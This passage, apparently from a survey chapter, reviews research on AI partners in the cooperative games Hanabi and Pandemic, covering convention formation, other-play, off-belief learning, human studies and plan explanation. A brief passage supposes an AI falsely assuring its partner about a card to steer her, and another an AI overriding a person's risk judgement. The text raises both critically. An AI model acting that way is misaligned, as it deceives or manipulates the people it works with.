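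Suppose the red stack is at 1, the others are empty, and nobody has discarded anything. The partner holds red 2, green 4, blue 4, white 5 and yellow 3, and has had no hints. The agent wants her to play the red 2 and keep the white 5, because there is only one 5 in each colour. She may discard any of the other three. It has nine legal hints:

| Hint | Cards it points to | Predicted response | Score |
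|---|---|---|---|
| Red | red 2 | play | 3 |
| Twos | red 2 | play | 3 |
| Fours | green 4, blue 4 | discard | 2 |
| Threes | yellow 3 | discard | 1 |
| Fives | white 5 | keep | 0 |
| Green | green 4 | play | rejected |
| Blue | blue 4 | play | rejected |
| White | white 5 | play | rejected |
| Yellow | yellow 3 | play | rejected |

"Green" is true, but she would probably try to play the card because, as far as she knows, it could be a green 1. "Fours" is safe because no stack is ready for a 4 of any colour. "Red" and "twos" tie, and the agent gives "red" because it checks colours before numbers and changes its choice only for a higher score. If the green 4 were a red 4, "red" would point to two cards, including one she should not play, so the agent would reject it and say "twos".

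Taken literally, the hint "red" means her card has about a 22% chance of being playable. Leaving aside any red cards in the agent's hand, nine red cards are unaccounted for, and only two of them are 2s. A player who took hints literally would hold the card until a second hint gave its number. She plays it after one hint only because she assumes the agent had a reason to mention it.

A limitation of the method is that the agent never gives a hint merely as a warning, because it gives hints no credit for cards that its partner would keep. In the row for fives, for example, the hint would protect the white 5, whose loss would lower the best possible score by a point.

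### When partners read hints differently

The prediction depends only on what a player knows about her cards, so the agent can apply the same rules to its own hand when its partner gives it a hint. If the partner calls one of the agent's cards red and a red card could be playable, the agent plays that card. Eger and colleagues call the version that does this the full agent. Their intentional agent chooses hints in the new way but takes its partner's hints literally.

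They ran 10,000 games for each pairing of these two agents and the Outer State baseline, always with the same shuffles:

| Pairing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline and baseline | 12.8 |
| Baseline and intentional | 13.0 |
| Baseline and full | 6.9 |
| Intentional and intentional | 12.6 |
| Intentional and full | 14.6 |
| Full and full | 17.1 |

Two full agents do best because the giver and the receiver interpret each hint the same way, and one hint is usually enough. When a full agent plays with the baseline, they misinterpret each other's hints. The baseline gives random hints when it has no better move, and the full agent takes them as requests to play cards that don't fit. The full agent gives hints that rely on inference, and the baseline keeps waiting for more information, which the full agent doesn't give.

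The two intentional agents have a milder form of this problem. Each gives hints that make sense only to a partner who looks for the purpose behind them, but neither looks for a purpose in the hints it receives, so the game stalls.

Eger and colleagues' version of Outer State scored 12.8 when playing with a copy of itself, below the 14.53 that Osawa reported for his. They do not explain the gap, and their baseline may be somewhat weaker than the original.

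### Playing with 224 people

The simulations could not show whether people read hints as the agent predicts. To find out, Eger and colleagues put the game online and invited players through social media, the website BoardGameGeek and a board-game forum on Reddit. 224 people finished at least one game, playing 1,211 games in total. Most were keen players of board or card games. Each person played the first game with one of the three agents, chosen at random and not identified, using one of five fixed decks. They then answered a survey and could play more games, each with a randomly chosen agent and a newly shuffled deck.

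In their first games, people who played with the intentional agent scored higher on average than those who played with the baseline (p < 0.0001) or the full agent (p = 0.0295). The difference between the full agent and the baseline was not quite significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.0715). So changing how the agent gave hints helped people who knew nothing about it, but having it also look for meaning in their hints lowered scores at first.

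Scores with the full agent varied widely. Its most common scores were slightly higher than the intentional agent's, but many games went badly, probably because the full agent acts on its guesses. If a person says "green" only to describe a card, the intentional agent waits for more information, while the full agent may play the card and use up one of the team's three mistakes. Such mistakes hurt a team more under the official rules than in the experiment, where Eger and colleagues, like earlier researchers, still counted a team's points after its third mistake.

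Over all 1,211 games, the full agent scored significantly higher than the baseline (p < 0.0001) and no longer differed significantly from the intentional agent. The paper gives no result for the intentional agent against the baseline over all games. Scores with the full agent rose slightly with practice, while scores with the baseline fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that people came to expect purposeful hints and were then caught off guard when the program paired them with the baseline. This is plausible, but people chose whether to keep playing, and the paper does not mention correcting for some people contributing many games.

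In the survey, people rated how much they enjoyed playing with the agent, how good it was at the game, and how intentional its play seemed. The more intentional an agent seemed, the more people liked playing with it (a rank correlation of 0.45) and the higher they rated its skill (0.52). These correlations don't show that seeming intentional caused the good ratings, since a player who has just had a good game may be generous on every question. Sauma Chacón asked a different question about Pandemic, how well people understood what the agent was doing, and a person can believe that a partner has a purpose without knowing what it is. In that study, ratings of skill had less to do with people's understanding of the agent.

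In NC State's *Making AI ‘Intentional’*, Chris Martens says that people found the full agent more fun and more intentional than any of the others, which goes further than the study's data. The paper reports a difference in enjoyment between the full and the intentional agent only among people who scored between 13 and 18. Of these, 10 out of 14 gave the full agent at least 3 out of 5, compared with 7 out of 33 for the intentional agent, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.0827).

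### Thinking time

Hanabi players also reveal information unintentionally, for example by hesitating. Eger, Martens, Sauma Chacón and colleagues (2021) extended their agent in *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players*. They tried two ways of inferring a person's plans from her moves, and also used the time she took over each move. A long pause usually means that she is less certain, so the agent can rely less on what the move seems to imply. The researchers ran one experiment on how the agents convey intentions and another on how the agents interpret people's actions. According to Eger's slides, an online experiment showed that timing can help.

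A Japanese study by Saito, Kato and Osawa, *協力ゲーム Hanabi における相手の思考時間を戦略の指標に加えたエージェントの開発と評価*, found no such benefit. Their agent adjusted how far it trusted its guesses about its own cards according to how long its partner had thought. Their hypothesis about thinking time proved correct, but using it did not significantly improve the agent's guesses or the score. People also found this agent less experienced and less intentional than the ordinary one.

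An agent's own timing can also inform its human partner. In another part of *Emergence of Cooperative Impression*, the agent normally took 3.5 seconds over a move but waited 7.5 seconds before giving a random hint and 9.5 before a random discard, as a person might hesitate over a poor option. Twenty participants played with this agent and with one that always took the same time. Their scores did not differ, and only eight of them noticed the difference in timing. Fifteen of them, now knowing that the timing differed, then compared the first agent with one whose pauses were random. They rated the agent with meaningful pauses as cleverer and its intentions as easier to understand.

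These pauses were staged, since the program didn't need the extra seconds. An AI that can speak can tell its partner directly that it has no good move or that it rated two plans nearly equal.

### Being taken for a person

Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams*, also built a Hanabi agent on Grice's maxims and tested it with people. Their agent uses implicature, the part of a message that the speaker leaves unsaid and the listener has to infer. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier studies in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* and ran their own with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They report that people were more likely to mistake Liang and colleagues' agent for a human, the only significant result from the survey questions.

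It suggests that the agent's hints resembled the ones people give, but it doesn't show that people understood the agent's intentions any better or played better with it. Siu and colleagues report that this agent and the one Eger and colleagues built both averaged about 15 points with human partners. Eger and colleagues expect, from their own experience of the game, that two people will score between 15 and 20 the first time they play together, so people paired with these agents did roughly as well as a weak pair of first-time partners.

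### From hints to sentences

The idea from this work that best applies to Pandemic is to predict how a partner will interpret a message before sending it. In the Atlanta position, the AI could draft several messages and predict the Researcher's turn after each one. It could then see that "Come to Atlanta" alone might not lead to the handover, and add the rules she is most likely to have forgotten.

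Idle remarks could cause the same kind of trouble as random hints did in Hanabi, because a person who assumes that every remark has a point will look for one even where there is none. If the AI mentions that Madrid has three cubes only to show that it has noticed, the Researcher could reasonably take this as a request to go there.

Predicting how a partner will respond is much harder when the AI can talk. A Hanabi agent can check every hint it could give, and it has to consider only whether its partner will play, discard or keep each card. An AI that talks can't check every possible sentence, and a person may answer with a question or a plan of her own. A language model could write candidate sentences and guess at her responses, but the small models that Yeh and colleagues tested did little better than chance at predicting a Pandemic player's choices. The AI also can't count on developing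 a shared shorthand with its partner. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) studied games in which partners have to describe abstract figures to each other, and found that language models and people each develop conventions, but not with each other. However, an AI in Pandemic has less need to guess than the full Hanabi agent, which had to gamble on what a hint meant, because it can ask its partner.

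The scoring carries over less well because it measures only whether the partner does what the agent wants. This is fairly safe in Hanabi, where the rules require every hint to be true. In Pandemic, falsely assuring the Researcher that the Madrid card is at the bottom of the deck might get them to Atlanta as reliably as honestly explaining the risk, and both messages would receive the same score.

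A hint also prompts a single action and gives no reason for it. That is often enough in Hanabi, where a player who acts on "red" sees at once whether the card fits, and can learn within a few turns how far to rely on her partner's hints. A player who makes the trip to Atlanta doesn't find out right away whether it helped. When deciding whether to go, she can judge the plan only by the AI's reasons and what she can see on the board.

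## How people fare with trained AI partners in Hanabi

Eger and colleagues wrote their agent's conventions by hand. Many later Hanabi agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program plays many games and gradually comes to favor the moves that lead to high scores. In self-play, the usual form of this training, the agent plays with copies of itself. By 2020, agents trained this way averaged about 24 points out of 25 in the two-player game when paired with a copy of themselves. Some of them averaged less than 3 when paired with agents trained separately in the same way.

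### How private conventions form

When self-play begins, a hint has only its literal meaning. Suppose the agent is told that its third card is blue, happens to play its first card, and the card fits. The reward makes it slightly more likely to play its first card the next time it hears "blue". Its copy changes in the same way, so saying "blue" becomes a good way to get a first card played. After millions of games, the two may have a reliable code. In another run with the same training method, "blue" could come to mean "discard your fourth card". The score gives no reason to prefer either code, because each works well with a partner who shares it.

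In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) turned this problem into a standard test. They released free software for running the game and set researchers two tasks. The first was to score well in self-play, and the second was to score well with unfamiliar partners after seeing ten games those partners had played among themselves. People manage something like the second task without preparation. Even beginners hint at playable cards in their first game and expect their partners to see why.

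Bard and colleagues trained agents in separate runs of one method, then tested ten of the best two-player agents with each other. Each agent scored at least 20 with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in cross-play, where agents play with partners they did not train with. Some scored almost nothing with any of the others. One agent trained by this method used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card in its hand, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

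Hand-written agents can be just as rigid. Arthur O'Dwyer's SmartBot averages 22.99 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, but it interprets every move as if its partner followed the same rules. When Bard and colleagues paired it with one of their trained agents, that agent made moves that SmartBot's rules treat as impossible, and SmartBot crashed. After simple repairs, the pair scored zero. Unlike Eger and colleagues, Bard and colleagues gave no points for games that ended on a third mistake.

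### Training without arbitrary signals

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its remedy with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they win only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and win a full point every time. Strangers who choose at random among those nine match one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. They should both choose the 0.9 lever instead, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

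Other-play changes what the training rewards in order to find choices of this kind. J(A, B) is the average score when strategy A plays with strategy B. Self-play maximises J(π, π), while other-play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so the training program shuffles the colour names separately for each player, and one player's blue may be the other's green. A code in which "blue" means "play your first card" then fails during training, but a hint that means "play the card I am pointing to" still works.

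Hu and colleagues added other-play to an existing self-play method and raised its average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents also trained to predict which of their own cards were playable, other-play raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07.

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In the 20 pairs of games played with the same deck, the team with the other-play agent scored higher in 15 and lower in three. Even so, 45% of games with the other-play agent ended early because the team made a third mistake, compared with 85% of games with the self-play agent. The averages include the points scored before those games ended.

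Other-play removes only the codes that depend on interchangeable labels. An agent trained with it can still give all five colours the same private meaning, and Hu and colleagues found one that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

### Starting from the literal meaning

A second method, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), starts with agents that take hints literally and then adds inference one step at a time. At level 1, the agent treats its partner's past moves as random but plans its own moves on the assumption that both will play well from now on. Suppose the partner says "green" at the start of the game. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the agent puts the chance that its card is playable at about 30%, leaving aside the cards it can see. A random partner would have been just as likely to point out a green 4, so the agent learns only the card's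 color from the hint, and it waits.

A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 player, who tends to share useful facts, so it can infer a little more from the hint "green" than the colour. Levels 3 and 4 each build on the level below in the same way. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has a single solution in principle, so separate training runs should arrive at nearly the same strategy.

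They tested the agents with their own copies, with versions from other training runs, and with a program that imitates people's moves on an online games platform:

| Agent | With its copy | In cross-play | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
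| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 result means that two players can average almost 21 points without conventions if both use the literal information very well. Conventions add about three points when an agent plays with a copy of itself. The level 1 agent scored lower than other-play when each played with its own copy, but it did better in the last column, which is the closest to play with people.

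### Learning from human games and written instructions

Neither method uses records of how people play. With enough records, a program can learn to predict what a person would do in each position and play that move. This clone repeats people's mistakes and often plays badly in positions that are rare in the records. Researchers therefore train a second agent to play well with the clone, but that agent may learn to exploit quirks of the clone that no person shares.

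*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that keeps an agent's moves close to human habits. It gives each move a weight of p × exp(Q/λ), where p is the probability that a person would make the move and Q is the score the agent expects from it. A higher λ gives human habit more weight. Suppose people choose move A 60% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth half a point more. With λ at 1, A has a weight of 0.60 and B about 0.16, so the agent plays A. With λ at 0.1, the half point counts for more and the agent plays B. The method uses a range of λ values to imitate players of different strengths, trains a partner for them, and searches again during the game to avoid serious errors.

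Hu and colleagues tested this agent in two large experiments with people. Paired with a varied group of players it had never met, it did better than human experts did with the same group. Experts who played repeatedly with both this agent and one trained on an ordinary clone did better with this one. This is the strongest result with real partners among these methods, but it depends on a large collection of human games, and nobody has published one that large for Pandemic.

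In 2023, Hengyuan Hu and Dorsa Sadigh proposed setting conventions by written instruction instead. According to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), a language model interprets the instruction and guides a smaller agent's training towards conventions that people can use. One attraction is that the human partner could read the same instruction before the game.

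### A test with simulated human partners

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, replaced the people with simulated players. They used more than 147,000 games from the website hanab.live to train four of these players, first by imitation and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. In positions from games they had not seen, the two-player versions chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time.

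Each competing agent plays 1,000 games with these simulated players. Its developers may study 3,079 human games, but Dizdarević and colleagues keep the simulated players on their own server so that nobody can train an agent to suit them. The first average scores, from June 2025, were as follows:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
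| Agent trained with a human clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Agent trained with a varied population | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation followed by restrained self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning, which used no human games, ranked first in two-player Hanabi. The agent trained with a clone did nearly as well, and a version whose clone had learned from the whole collection of games scored 22.59. That score is somewhat inflated because the simulated partners had learned from the same games.

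The agent trained only to imitate people came last, although it predicted their moves better than any other agent that took the prediction test. One wrong move can lead it to a position unlike any in the games it learned from, where its next move is more likely to be wrong too. This suggests that a Pandemic program that predicts its partner's usual moves well would still need its own planner.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played only 100 games in each condition. A written description of the website's conventions nearly doubled its two-player score but made little difference with three players. Even with the description, it scored zero in at least half of its two-player games.

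The people in the recorded games all used versions of one community's written conventions, so an agent that works well with the simulated players may not work well with a beginner. Dizdarević and colleagues also say that the simulated players still need testing in games with real people.

### Language models as partners

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and no people took part. In one condition, the prompt gave each model the basic state of the game. In another, the prompt also included strategy advice and a list of what each card could still be. In a third, the models had to track those possibilities in their own notes.

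With the list, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points. Grok-3-mini scored highest in three-player games (18.0) and four-player games (17.4). Models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13, while the others scored below 10. Four of the best models scored 2.7 points lower on average when they had to rely on their own notes. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23.

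These teams kept their points, rather than scoring zero, when they lost a game by making a third mistake, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table above. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 14.2 under this scoring in two-player games with a copy of itself.

Mixing different language models in a team caused less trouble than mixing separately trained agents that had learned only Hanabi. In the condition with notes, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, and in the five-player game the single Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points. Language models are all trained on large amounts of human writing, which probably gives them more common ground than two agents that each developed their own code. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only this pair of models.

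Newer models still misread each other when a signal has no obvious meaning. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on several small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). In one, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to the second with a light, which costs nothing. The second player then guesses the animal, and the team gains 10 points for a right guess or loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also pay 5 points to remove a wall so that the second can see the animal. Strangers cannot know whether the light means "cat" or "dog", so they should remove the wall and take a certain net gain of 5 points.

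The models usually did worse than that. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that either meaning was arbitrary but still used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 decided the natural meaning was "dog". More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, while some smaller models nearly always removed it. In a reduced version of Hanabi, the models often failed for a similar reason. The player receiving a hint assumed every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player giving the hint had not followed that rule.

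Hayler and colleagues improved the models' play with a short instruction to avoid any signal that an equally good convention could replace. The models then consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. In Pandemic, an AI can avoid such signals by asking the Researcher for her card.

### Twenty-nine people and two partners

People may score well with a partner they didn't enjoy playing with and wouldn't choose again. Siu and colleagues studied this in 2021 with 29 adults. After a practice game, each participant played three games with SmartBot and three with an other-play agent. About half started with each agent, and none knew which one they had. They rated each game on 12 statements about topics such as teamwork and trust, and at the end they compared the two partners directly. The researchers had expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular, since its training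 prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). People did better in their second set of three games than in their first, whichever agent they had, which suggests they were adapting to their partners.

When people compared the two agents directly, they clearly preferred SmartBot to the other-play agent. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also considered it more reliable and a better player, with a better grasp of the game. Only the question about mental effort produced no clear preference, and some people explained that the other-play agent took little effort because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

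The gap between the two agents' ratings was wider among experienced players. Nineteen participants rated their experience with Hanabi above 5 out of 7. They and the ten less experienced players gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than the others did on teamwork, comfort, and mutual understanding. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner prevents this. SmartBot uses common human conventions, so experts could rely on what they already knew.

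Three people each scored 24 in a game with the other-play agent, the highest score anyone reached with it. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with that agent, but 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

With 29 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in score. It also compared only two agents, so it can't show that people generally prefer hand-written rules to learned strategies. But it does show that skill alone doesn't make a partner welcome or easy to follow. Human partners could similarly resist a Pandemic program with an excellent win rate.

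### What predicts a good rating

Siu and colleagues later tested more people and more agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). The 241 participants each played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. The pool included SmartBot, other-play, three levels of off-belief learning, and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The researchers left out the first game with each agent and added up the answers to six questions to get a teamwork rating.

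The off-belief agents were among the best rated, so people can like a partner that learned to play without human examples. Participants rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly. Siu and colleagues regard this as consistent with their 2021 study, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. The difference may be due to who took part. Most of the newer participants came from a general pool of research volunteers, so the group probably included fewer keen Hanabi players, and the less experienced players in 2021 had also rated the two agents similarly.

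Before these games, Siu and colleagues had measured how each agent behaved when it played with other programs. They then compared these measurements, and the scores people achieved, with the teamwork ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 none:

| Property | All agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| How closely one player's move relates to the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
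| Variety of the agent's moves | not significant | 0.30 |
| Variety of its pairs of moves and responses | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Average score with its copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Average score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | not significant |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often it plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Average score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |

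Several measures of how an agent plays with other programs predicted people's ratings of it better than the score they achieved with it did. The first three properties are the best candidates, since the next four predicted ratings no better than the human score once RandomBot was left out. Even the link between successive moves accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings, or a ninth without RandomBot. The researchers fitted a curve to that measure, so a closer link isn't always better. The 241 participants rated only eight kinds of agent, which is too few to separate the effect of one property from another with much confidence.

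Siu and colleagues estimate that if an agent discarded playable cards one percentage point more often, its rating would fall by 9 points on a scale of 35. No agent except RandomBot did this more than about 0.5% of the time, so the estimate goes beyond what they observed. But they have other evidence that such moves annoy people. Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses after a played card, the agent's information already showed that the card would not fit. In 13% of the presses after a discard, it showed that the card was playable.

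Some moves look like mistakes only because their benefit comes later. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid such moves, or explaining them to the human partner beforehand. Avoiding them would weaken play in Pandemic, where good plans often accept a danger now for a cure later. When the AI asks the Researcher to come to Atlanta while Madrid has three cubes, the request may look like a mistake to her, much as a wasted card did to the Hanabi players. Neither study measured how much an explanation would have changed people's minds.

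## Deciding what to say about a plan

An AI player could tell its partner every move in a plan, every rule the plan depends on and the result of every simulation. Few people would listen to all of that, so the AI has to choose what to say. A useful starting point is what two players must know and intend before they have a joint plan.

### What makes a plan shared

*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) illustrates the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity with two flatmates, John and Bob, who clean their living room. Each is committed to the cleaning, adjusts to what the other is doing, and is prepared to help. Their individual plans must also mesh. If John will only use environmentally friendly products and Bob means to use the cheap ones they already have, they both want a clean room but can't yet carry out their plans together. Bratman's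 account rules out resolving this by deception, such as Bob lying about what is in the bucket.

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives conditions that he considers sufficient for a shared intention. One is that each person's intention lasts, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does. He doesn't require them to have the same reasons. The Researcher might go to Atlanta because she wants the cure, or because she is curious about how well the AI plays. The AI therefore doesn't have to convince her of all its reasons when it explains the plan.

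*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops a theory called SharedPlans. A group has a collaborative plan when its members agree on a recipe, meaning a set of actions that would do the job. They must also intend that the group succeeds and that the others succeed in their parts, and someone must have a plan for each part. Any of this may be incomplete at first. The theory is a specification for computer agents, so it is useful even to someone who doubts that a program can intend anything. In the paper's main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they both make dessert. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she needs to know whether he will want the same pan at the same time.

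These conditions imply four things that a message about a joint plan must contain, unless the partner already knows them:

- **The goal.** The Researcher can't intend that the team cures blue next turn if she has heard only "Come to Atlanta".
- **Each player's part.** She has to hand over her blue card, and she has to know that the AI will use it for a cure, since otherwise she has no reason to make the trip. She doesn't need to know what the AI will do with its remaining actions.
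- **The order.** The handover has to come before the AI's turn, and she must not spend the card on a flight first.
- **When the plan lapses.** Her four actions come before any new cards, and the AI needs only one action for the cure, so new cards can't prevent it unless they end the game. Her trip to Madrid on the following turn is less certain, because by then another city may be in greater danger.

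A short message can cover all four: "Bring me your blue card in Atlanta this turn, and I'll cure blue with my first action. Then wait in New York so you can clear Madrid quickly next turn, unless another city needs you more."

Philosophers disagree about whether a shared plan creates obligations. Margaret Gilbert holds that any joint commitment does, while Bratman thinks obligations arise in some cases, such as when people exchange promises. On either view, a player who has spent her turn on a plan needs to hear when her partner gives it up. Sfikas and Liapis's program makes a new plan after every decision, so it would need a step that compares the new plan with the one it last described to its partner.

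### Correcting the partner's picture of the game

The message above tells the Researcher what to do but not why that is better than going to Madrid. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a good plan can look wrong to someone who has a different picture of the task. An explanation should correct the differences that make the plan look wrong and leave out the rest.

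They call each picture a model. It contains the present situation, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs. The planner has its own model, A, and an estimate of its partner's model, H. Its plan π has the lowest possible cost in A. An explanation is a set E of corrections to H, all taken from A, and it is complete if

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

The left side is the cost of the plan in the partner's corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. So once she accepts the corrections, she can find no better plan. The smallest complete set of corrections is called a minimally complete explanation. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines explanation this way.

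Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it drives, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted action to someone who doesn't know this, and telling them this one fact is enough to justify it. But such a short explanation can fail when the person learns more. The robot must also lower its torso before driving, and tucking the arm does this automatically. A person who learns that the torso must be low, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, will think the robot has skipped a step. The researchers therefore define a second, usually longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the person learns later about the robot. It would suit a long game in which a beginner keeps learning rules.

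The same method works on a simplified version of the Atlanta position. Suppose the players judge a plan by how many actions the team needs to cure blue and remove the three cubes from Madrid, ignoring any new cubes. Going to Atlanta first takes seven actions: two to bring and hand over the card, one to cure blue, three to reach Madrid and one to clear it. A novice who doesn't know that one action can clear the city after the cure will count nine. Going to Madrid first takes ten: the Researcher uses two to get there, three to treat the cubes, three to reach Atlanta and one to hand over the card, and the AI uses one to cure blue. Suppose also that both players consider the danger of leaving three cubes on Madrid as bad as losing two actions.

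| Plan | Cost to a player who knows the rule | Cost to the novice |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta first | 7 + 2 = 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Madrid first | 10 | 10 |

The novice prefers Madrid, but the AI can change her mind by telling her that she can clear Madrid with one action after the cure. If she already knows that a Scientist needs only four cards and that a Researcher can pass any city card, the AI can leave both out. But if she thinks every cure takes five cards, the plan looks impossible to her, so the AI also needs to tell her that a Scientist needs only four.

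The example also shows that model reconciliation can't settle a disagreement about how much a risk matters. If she considers the danger to Madrid as bad as losing four actions, going to Atlanta is equivalent to 11 actions for her and going to Madrid to 10, even when she knows every rule. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that a designer could count preferences as part of the model. The AI would then "correct" how much she fears an outbreak, although her judgement may be better than its own. Since both players want to win, they disagree partly about a fact, namely how much an outbreak in Madrid would lower the team's chances. The AI can try to estimate this, but no rule of the game gives the answer.

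Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the planner's model is correct, though they allow the person to dispute it and have it changed. The published planners for Pandemic lose most of their games, so when the planner's model differs from the person's, the planner's may well be wrong.

In their computer experiments on three standard planning problems, an explanation could sometimes leave out most of the facts the imagined partner was missing. They removed facts at random from the partner's model. When ten facts were missing, two or three were enough to justify a plan for stacking blocks, and one or two were enough for a planetary rover's plan. In a delivery problem with five missing facts, the explanation needed four or all five.

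Finding the shortest explanation is slow because the program has to work out the best plan again for each set of corrections it considers. In the block-stacking problem, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three missing facts, but the slowest search with ten missing facts took nearly two hours. The method also assumes that the program has the partner's model and that the partner can find the best plan in it.

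None of this is realistic for Pandemic, where even the AI can't find the best plan. A practical version could compare only two plans, the AI's own and the one its partner probably prefers, and check a short list of rules that beginners tend to forget. The AI would still have to choose between explanations of equal length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some explanations more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

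### "Why not go to Madrid?"

If a partner asks about the plan she prefers, the AI doesn't have to guess which one it is. A contrastive explanation tells her why the AI chose its plan instead of hers. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes how to produce one by turning her question into a constraint. If she asked "Why not go to Madrid?", the planner would require the Researcher to end her turn in Madrid, search again, and compare the best plan it finds with its original proposal.

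This avoids guessing what she believes, but the AI still has to work out what she means. She may be asking why nobody is helping Madrid. On its own turn, the AI could reach the city in three moves and remove one cube with its last action, though this would delay the cure. Constraining where the Researcher goes would never produce that plan, so the AI may need to ask her which question she means.

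In a problem without chance, an AI can explain why one plan is better than another by comparing the actions and resources each requires. In Pandemic, either plan may turn out better depending on the cards, so the explanation has to compare the probabilities of their possible outcomes.

Suppose an earlier epidemic has put infection cards back on top of the deck, twelve of them remain, including Madrid, and the players turn over two per turn. If the Researcher goes to Atlanta, four cards will come up before she can clear Madrid. The chance that Madrid is one of them is 4/12, or one in three, leaving aside new epidemics and outbreaks in neighbouring cities. If she goes to Madrid and removes two cubes, one more cube there can't cause an outbreak, but the cure will come at least a round later. An honest answer gives both the risk and the delay: "There's a one-in-three chance of an outbreak in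 Madrid before you get there. If you go now, there's almost no chance of one, but we'll cure blue at least a round later."

She may then ask which plan is more likely to win. The AI can estimate this by simulating many games from each plan. If the team wins 45% of 400 simulated games after one plan and 41% of 400 after the other, the difference of four percentage points is smaller than its margin of error, which is about seven points, so the AI should tell her that the plans are about equally good. It can narrow the margin by running more games or using the same shuffles for both plans. The estimate also depends on how well the simulated players play after the first few moves.

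Giving the odds beforehand also helps her judge the plan afterwards. If the AI only assures her that Atlanta is the better choice and Madrid then has an outbreak, she may conclude that the advice was bad. She has less reason to think so if she knew the risk was one in three and accepted it.

*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) tested simulation-based explanations in Diplomacy, a war game in which seven players form and break alliances. The program simulates the next turn many times with a proposed move and averages how well each player does. It can also show the other players' most likely moves and which players seem to share interests. In the test, 23 people who knew the game saw three positions, each with a stronger and a weaker option. They said how willing they were to choose each option, both before and after an explanation.

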